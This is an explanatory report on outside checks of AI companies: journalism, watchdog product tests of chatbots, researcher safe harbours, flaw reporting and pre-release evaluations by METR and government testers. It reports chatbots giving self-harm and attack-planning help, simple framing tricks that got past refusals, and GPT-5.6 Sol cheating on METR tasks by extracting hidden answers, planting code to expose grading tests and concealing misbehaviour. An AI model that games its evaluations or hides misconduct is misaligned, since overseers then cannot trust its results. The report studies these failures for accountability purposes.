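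The day after the article, the US senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation and asked Meta for drafts of the rules. Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.

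Besides deleting the passages, Meta said two weeks after the article that it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and that it would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to those characters.

The first of these changes in conduct is strong evidence that outside pressure can work. Before any official intervened, Meta removed the exact passages that Reuters had asked about. The causes of the later changes are less certain, because by then Meta also faced senators, regulators and lawsuits. It is unknown whether fewer children came to harm. Finding out would require evidence about children's conversations and what happened to the children afterwards, which a change in an internal rule doesn't provide.

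Journalists can also help officials who lack inside information. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had gone a week without noticing what its models were doing. Eleven days later, the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) cited the report in a letter from several states to OpenAI.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Some accusations concern a company's whole strategy. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's retreat in February from its pledge to pause. The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged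 from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for safety-minded developers to be among the leaders. No system card can settle that argument, because it depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped. The statement is therefore harder to verify than the charge against xAI. It is also not mainly about a broken promise, because Anthropic had openly withdrawn its commitment to pause.

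On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The announcement came less than two weeks after the statement, but Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. The statement may have added to the pressure, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the delay.

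### What it costs to criticise

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. At the time, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to change from a nonprofit-controlled company into a more conventional business, and several of the nonprofits had campaigned against it.

Calvin said a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena at his home in the evening, and that it sought, among other things, his private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and former OpenAI employees.

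OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was involved. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Both groups said Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation justifies questions about Musk and money, but it is a less convincing reason to ask for Encode's messages about a state safety law or the names of the Midas Project's contacts. Even some people at OpenAI were uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

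A small nonprofit has to find a lawyer even to object to a subpoena, while a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford to send dozens. The subpoenas didn't stop Encode or the Midas Project from criticising OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later. But former employees may now be more reluctant to talk to watchdogs if they think the company might obtain their messages.

Employees who object can lose more than outside critics. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* describes a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who says the company fired them for raising concerns about Grok. A court will have to decide whether that was why they were fired.

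### What accusers can't see

The treatment of insiders matters because outsiders depend on them for the most damaging evidence. Reuters needed the document itself to report on Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which nobody could have read by comparing the company's public promises with its products.

The California lawsuit suggests that many safety incidents can stay hidden from the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, a watchdog that read everything OpenAI published would have missed about two-thirds of them. The state also complains that OpenAI has not given it full details, even under subpoena.

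Leaked documents are good evidence about a particular company but a poor basis for comparing companies. A company with many unhappy employees, or with reporters who follow it closely, will look worse than one whose staff keep quiet.

### Promises that are hard to break

Much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is too vague for a watchdog to test. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the framework's clearer structure but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its own Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and its leadership can overrule the group. The framework gives examples of suitable safeguards, but OpenAI says they are not a definitive checklist.

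Some of this flexibility is reasonable. Developers are still learning which safeguards work, and a rigid list could force them to keep using a poor method after finding a better one. But the flexibility also means an outsider can rarely prove a breach. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex got as far as it did because one line of the framework seemed to require a specific safeguard in a specific situation.

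Precise commitments are risky for the company, though. xAI would have avoided the charge over Grok Code Fast 1 if it had promised only to "take honesty seriously", or if it had kept the test result private. A developer that sees rivals get into trouble over precise commitments has a reason to make fewer of them.

SB 53 could strengthen this incentive, because it fines companies for breaking promises whose content they largely choose. Johnston told Nolan that the law requires little more than a safety plan of the company's choice and honesty about it, and that the company can change the plan as needed. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can therefore weaken it before the next release.

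In response to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI said that future versions of its framework would state explicitly that the misalignment safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy. That would make the rule clearer, but it would also mean that OpenAI could release a similar model with the same safeguards without giving the Midas Project grounds for complaint.

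## Outside tests of products already on the market

A watchdog can test a company's product even when the company's promises are too vague to check. It signs up like any other customer, runs a series of trials and counts how often the product fails. Unlike the evaluators companies invite to examine new models, it doesn't need the company's permission.

The tester first chooses a harm, such as a chatbot teaching a child to hide an eating disorder. The next step is to prepare test cases, which might be photographs, written questions or accounts for imaginary users, and to decide what will count as a failure. The tester then runs every case, saves the outputs and calculates a failure rate:

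failure rate = outputs judged to be failures ÷ all outputs

A careful tester shows the company the results, gives it time to respond before publishing them, and repeats the test later to see whether anything has changed.

The failure rate depends heavily on which cases the tester uses. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to half of the questions that a tester wrote to provoke it, that doesn't mean half of its ordinary conversations are harmful. Failure rates are more useful for comparing several products on the same cases, or one product at different times.

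### Gender Shades and the retest

The clearest before-and-after evidence is now old and concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such systems, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports that the photo collections researchers normally used for such tests consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, 79.6 percent in one collection and 86.2 percent in another. Software could therefore do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a good average score. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of photographs of members of parliament, 44.6 percent of them women and 46.4 percent darker-skinned. None of the three systems got more than 1 percent of the lighter-skinned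 men wrong, but their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 percent.

The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 and published the results, with the companies' names, about seven weeks later. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the new versions. They also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

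| Company | In the first test? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them. All face-analysis software might have been improving quickly at the time anyway, but the error rates of Amazon and Kairos, which the first test did not name, help to rule this out. More than a year after that test, their rates were still about as high as those of the named companies had been at the start.

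The comparison has a serious gap. Nobody ran the test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast those two were improving. Still, the named companies' error rates fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. To have improved that much, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate between 49 and 62 percent, which is no better than guessing. Amazon therefore probably improved less, though the argument is weaker for Kairos.

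Two companies also make a very small comparison group, and one of them, Kairos, had itself been affected by Gender Shades. Raji and Buolamwini included it partly because it had responded publicly to that study.

Results can depend on who runs the test. IBM ran its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99 percent.

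### What the companies fixed

The improvement may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested companies on several face-analysis tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification. Outsiders had publicly tested both companies on that task, and both had released updates afterwards. The racial disparities that NIST later found across the industry were in a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. A company that corrects only what outsiders measure can greatly improve its test results while its systems improve little overall.

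IBM's effort to make its software work on a wider range of faces also intruded on people's privacy. The company built a collection of photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use.

In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until there was a federal law regulating the technology. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades in letters to companies and regulators, so the research probably helped, but the timing suggests the protests prompted the decisions.

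All this is strong evidence that conduct changed but much weaker evidence that harm fell, since nobody measured whether fewer people suffered from the software's mistakes.

### Imaginary teenagers

Recent tests have focused on whether chatbots are safe for children. These tests are harder to score because the tester has to decide whether a reply is harmful instead of checking it against a known correct answer.

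The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds for its report *Fake friend* (2025). One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The researchers recorded conversations of up to two hours. Kaun (2026), CCDH's head of public affairs, reports that ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote suicide notes within 72 minutes. When ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

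CCDH also ran a larger test, collecting 1,200 responses to 60 prepared prompts, with 20 prompts for each of the three cases, according to Vilcarino (2025). Collecting an average of 20 responses per prompt is sensible because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The group classified more than half of the responses as dangerous, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS. The chatbot typically gave a warning first and then the dangerous information. But the test still covered only 60 prompts, and a different 60 might have given quite a different figure.

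OpenAI replied that it was still working on the problem. The same month, it released GPT-5, which used a new method for handling risky requests. CCDH tested GPT-5 too and, according to Kaun, found harmful content in 53 percent of responses, compared with 43 percent for the previous model. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99 percent of its responses, up from 9 percent.

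The second comparison is more convincing than the first. The Associated Press reported that more than half of the older model's responses in the August test were dangerous. If so, a rate of 53 percent for GPT-5 would be no clear change. The 43 percent may come from a different set of prompts. Different prompts could not easily explain a jump from 9 to 99 percent, and it is also simpler to judge whether a response invites another question than whether it is harmful.

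### Ten chatbots and a planned attack

In late 2025 CCDH and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by asking them for help with violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and gave clues to their intentions, such as racist remarks.

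Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. The worst two were Perplexity, which helped in 100 percent of its responses, and Meta AI, which helped in 97 percent, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped, and Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses.

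Gizmodo thought the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour. That is a good reason to ignore small differences between chatbots, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is very large. Kaun argues that Claude's results prove effective safeguards are technically possible and that most companies "just choose not to use them". The first claim is persuasive. However, a chatbot could get a perfect score on such a test by refusing everything, including a pupil's innocent question about the history of political assassinations, and a company might have weaker safeguards partly to avoid such refusals. It would still be hard to defend a chatbot that helped every time.

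Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) reports that online-safety workers from several European countries asked how the companies had responded to CCDH's research. They were told that Anthropic and OpenAI had said they were constantly improving their safety features, which doesn't commit either company to anything.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI made a larger change in August 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) lists stronger protections around suicide, self-harm, and romantic or sexual chats. By then several teenagers who used chatbots had killed themselves, so OpenAI had more urgent reasons to act than the failure rate a watchdog had reported.

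Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens and in October called it an "unacceptable risk". Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the product refused sexual roleplay, as promised, but failed on three of the five severe harms that the group treats as red lines. Other protections had failed or got worse. OpenAI objected that the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work.

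Common Sense Media also found that the teen version had mostly stopped asking the follow-up questions that keep users talking. CCDH had measured similar behaviour in 99 percent of GPT-5's responses, so the change may be a response to criticism. But the chatbot still used other language to invite teenagers to stay, even when the tester posed as someone in crisis. As with face analysis, the company may have fixed only the most visible form of the problem.

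CCDH published another test in November 2026, of OpenAI's child safety promises. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41 percent of the responses were harmful, and simple tricks to get round the safeguards doubled this to 82 percent. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, but ChatGPT almost never did so in the test.

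The drop from 53 percent to 41 would be reliable evidence of improvement in ChatGPT only if CCDH had used the same prompts, accounts and standard of harm both times. The 82 percent result shows how much the outcome can depend on how the tester asks.

Even so, fifteen months after *Fake friend*, CCDH could still get ChatGPT to write a farewell letter for an imaginary 13-year-old. In the same amount of time after the first Gender Shades test, Microsoft and Megvii had nearly eliminated the face analysis errors that the researchers had complained about. Part of the reason may be that guessing someone's sex from a photograph is a narrow task, which companies could improve by training on more varied faces, whereas a teenager can ask for dangerous advice in many different ways.

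CCDH's work may have more effect in court. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents. CCDH says its *Fake friend* research is helping the state's case. CCDH campaigns for stricter regulation of chatbots, which gives it an interest in alarming results. A court can make CCDH defend its methods and make OpenAI produce evidence about how its safeguards really work.

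### Bans and lawsuits

Many of these tests involve asking a chatbot for things its maker forbids users to request. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that uncovers safety flaws. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Companies need such rules to stop criminals, but the rules also let them close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

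Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. The company repeatedly suspended the artist without refunds, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and blocked the credit cards and email addresses needed to open new accounts. In its terms, the company warned that if anyone knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

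A company could also sue testers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that allows civil claims against people who use a computer system without authorisation. Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

It is hard to know how much research these threats prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with people who had chosen to do safety research, so they could not hear from everyone who had been too worried to start. Most of the evidence is also from 2024 or earlier. CCDH, at least, has kept publishing tests of ChatGPT, though it has faced another kind of pressure. Its chief executive was on a list of people banned from travelling to the United States.

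### What testers can't see

A tester with a secure account still can't control the product, which the company may change without announcing it. Fortune (2023) reported an early example. Researchers asked ChatGPT whether 17077 is a prime number and told it to show its reasoning. It showed its reasoning in March 2023 but had stopped doing so by June, and the researchers didn't know why. Anyone comparing two rounds of tests needs to know which version they tested each time.

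Outsiders also can't easily tell which safeguard worked or failed. When a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked the question or the answer. Some safeguards operate after the conversation. Kaun describes how OpenAI staff noticed signs of possible violence in a user's chats and banned the account, but did not alert the police. Months later, that user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A test of ChatGPT's answers would not have revealed the monitoring or the decision not to alert the police.

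OpenAI's objection to the Common Sense Media test could be right. For example, a short test with a new account might miss a safeguard that depends on information built up over weeks of use. But OpenAI has the evidence, and it could settle the argument by letting outsiders test the complete system. Product testing can't reveal some facts, such as the internal rules for Meta's chatbots that Reuters obtained.

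### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their products in good faith. A *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue them. A *technical safe harbour* is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the research, or to restore the accounts if that happens.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or exposing private data, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days so that the company could fix the problem.

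Criminals might claim to be researchers, but under the proposal the legal protection would depend on what people actually did, and someone who used a flaw to cause harm would lose it. The technical promise is harder because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal law, which in some places makes it illegal to generate certain images even for a test.

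Companies have adopted only parts of this. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the exact limits remained unclear. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as finding ways to break into accounts, and reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. That discretion greatly weakens the protection, because the company would be judging someone whose findings had just embarrassed it.

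In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't name any company that has adopted the safe harbour.

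CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI chose the members of its testing network and commissioned their work, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic required researchers to notify it before disclosing a vulnerability, although it said it supported their right to publish. Such arrangements can find flaws, but a group like CCDH needs to be free to choose its own questions and publish answers the company dislikes.

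### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

A trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards will often work on others. Whoever discovers it should ideally tell every affected company, but each has its own form and its own definition of a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that the number of questions ranged from 7 to 53. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

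Their solution, FLARE-AI, is a free online form that produces one standard report for several recipients. It has only six compulsory questions and shows optional ones where they are relevant. The user can send the report to developers, public databases of AI incidents, and organisations that coordinate repairs, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled flaws in ordinary software. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the centre's experts will review a report and, if it is serious enough, contact the affected companies.

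Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) launched FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. At launch it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly. Other organisations would get a report only if the person who found the flaw downloaded it and sent it to them. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta advised on the design, but that doesn't commit those companies to accepting reports from the system, let alone acting on them.

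## Tests of new models by invited outside evaluators

Developers sometimes let outsiders test a model before its release. An invited evaluator can get things that an ordinary customer can't, such as a version of the model without its usual safeguards, or the full reasoning behind its answers. In return, the evaluator usually has to accept the developer's timetable and keep the developer's information confidential.

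METR, one of the main evaluators, is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, especially in AI research. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive the people they work for. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, so they can draw on official expertise in weapons and hacking. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

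### Ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. Before the release, METR assessed how well the model could do AI research and development. Anthropic worries that a model able to automate such work could speed up progress enough to threaten international security, so its safety framework sets a threshold for this ability. Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress.

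The evaluator and the developer first agree on terms. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an "unpaid agreement", and it probably had similar terms for its previous evaluation of an Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1. Evaluators also have to promise confidentiality. METR used one source of information about Mythos 5.1 that it couldn't disclose.

Anthropic published METR's account of the work in the model's system card. METR had ten business days of access through an API, a connection that lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. It could also read the model's reasoning. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests), answered a questionnaire, and let METR interview an Anthropic researcher.

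METR ran only a few tests of its own. In one, the model competed to train a small language model efficiently and had a clear score to improve. In another, called Sunlight, it had to do open-ended research and write a report. A third tested the model's reasoning about conceptual arguments.

An evaluator also has to draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model needs software around it, known as a harness, to run programs and use tools. A poor harness or a badly worded instruction can make a capable model look weak. An evaluator who reads the model's reasoning may be able to tell whether the model misunderstood a task or couldn't do it. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that expert researchers struggle to get the most scientific help out of its models. An evaluator with ten days has little time to learn how, while customers will have months.

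Mythos 5.1 generally did better than the models then available to the public. It did particularly well in the training competition, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. It was below expert level in the two tests that required more judgement. METR concluded that the model would noticeably speed up researchers but probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

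The last steps are drafting and review. For Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first version, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The Mythos 5.1 account takes up about two pages of the system card. In it, METR suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their productivity gain from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which they had put at about four times. But this criticism made the earlier model seem less powerful and therefore less dangerous, so Anthropic had little reason to object.

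METR explains in a footnote that it was not trying to verify whether Mythos 5.1 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. But Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not cross its threshold comes immediately after METR's account, so a reader could easily assume that METR had confirmed it.

METR made its own judgement, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic. If the company had left out an important result or made a mistake in its benchmarks, METR might not have noticed.

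### Repeating a test, replacing it or reviewing the reasoning

METR could have checked Anthropic's work more directly by rerunning some of the 212 benchmarks, which the Frontier Model Forum calls replication. Replication is especially useful when a model falls just below a danger threshold, because a small error could change the conclusion. It can expose faulty code, biased scoring, or a result that changes when someone slightly rewords the question. To do it properly, the evaluator needs nearly the same version of the model and a full record of the original test, which companies may be unwilling to share.

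Replicating a test can't show that the test was good. If a hacking test mainly measures puzzle-solving, a second team can repeat it perfectly and still learn little about real attacks. An evaluator can look for such problems by reviewing the test's design, or avoid them by using a different method.

Different test methods can give very different results for the same model. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, did well in OpenAI's simulated network attacks but failed all of the security company Irregular's more realistic ones. Both results could be right, since the tests measured different things, but either one alone would have given a misleading idea of the model's ability.

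An evaluator can also review how the developer gets from its test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Common mistakes include treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none, and assuming that attackers won't try some simple trick. An evaluator can spot such errors from company documents without using the model, but the actual safeguards may not work as the documents describe.

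METR mostly used a different method on Mythos 5.1, along with the company's own data. Readers of METR's account cannot tell whether another team would have got the same 212 scores.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR more access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions (METR, 2026).

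METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours.

But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

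| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, since it may also be able to solve the task without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

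METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but METR's main test provided little evidence for it.

OpenAI had noticed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and had told METR. METR found this reassuring, taking it as a sign that the company would also detect something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power.

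This is partly reasonable, because a company that monitors its models and reports embarrassing incidents is more trustworthy than one that does neither. But catching a model that hides its misbehaviour badly is weak evidence that the company could catch one that hides it well. METR recognises this, and warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. It says a normal pre-release evaluation can't distinguish better behaviour from better concealment, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

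### What a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. The model may still fail quite often. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians find the 95 percent upper bound by asking which failure rate would make a clean run only 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

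The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent. A model that fails once in every 100 uses would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. Over a million similar requests, that model would fail about 10,000 times.

An evaluator who wanted to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses would need about three million trials without a failure. This might be feasible with short questions that a computer can mark, but not with tasks that take a model hours.

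The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 requests are 30 questions asked ten times each, and the model responds to a question the same way every time, there are in effect only 30 trials. The upper bound is then 10 percent.

Even a million trials without a failure would provide little assurance if they didn't resemble real use. Attackers keep searching until they find a request that works, and then they can use it repeatedly or share it. Evaluators therefore also do red teaming, in which testers search for such requests themselves. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't prove that there are none, because the testers might have found one with more time.

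Tests of ability have a similar problem, because a model that fails every task in a set may succeed with better tools.

### What the evaluator can't see

Researchers call it black-box access when an evaluator can only send a model requests and read its answers. Seeing the model's reasoning adds useful information, but the evaluator still can't examine the model's weights, how the company trained it, or how staff use it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has offered little estimate of how much this affects its results.

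Evaluators are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the model's limits. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper bound on its abilities. METR again used additional information from Anthropic to reach a conclusion. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

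Anthropic's own tests have the same weakness. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research ability, so the company did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied most on its staff's experience of using the model at work, which an outsider with API access can't observe.

The timing of a test is another difficulty. METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, recorded its observations on 23 September 2026 and published them on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. Early testing gives a company time to fix problems, but later changes to the model may make the results out of date. Late testing covers the version people will use, but by then the company may already have announced a launch date. Testing both versions would be best, but it would take more of the evaluator's scarce time.

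Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the field has no standard for what a rigorous examination involves. One evaluator may therefore get ten days and access to the model's reasoning while another gets much less, and both can call their work independent testing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much more internal information, and some developers have proposed going further by placing evaluators inside the company.

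### Models withheld from the British institute

Governments can also stop an invited evaluator from seeing a model. The UK's AI Security Institute had been testing leading developers' models before release, but only because the developers allowed it. In September 2026 Anthropic didn't give it Mythos 5.1. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

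On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

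*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior US official told Politico the policy applied "because they're American companies". The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible concern about a model that might find flaws in government software, but a weaker reason for making the British wait for models already on sale. The official also said the policy applied to every new frontier model, but the institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before their release.

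Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously, because earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

METR still tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so both models had some outside evaluation. But its tests were a poor replacement for the British institute's work, which also covers how people could misuse a model. METR looked at AI research, and for Opus 5.5 it explicitly didn't assess alignment.

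The Trump administration soon reversed the restriction, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, has a section on tests by the British institute, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The institute had apparently regained its access, but the episode showed that it could easily lose it again.

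### Whether findings change releases

Outside evaluators have led companies to fix safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer for the customer. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take control of that computer, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

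The same month, Anthropic said American and British government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so its safeguards didn't detect them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Both accounts come from companies that wanted to appear cooperative. Still, the repairs closely match the flaws the testers reported, so the testing very probably led to the repairs. Neither company said it had delayed a release.

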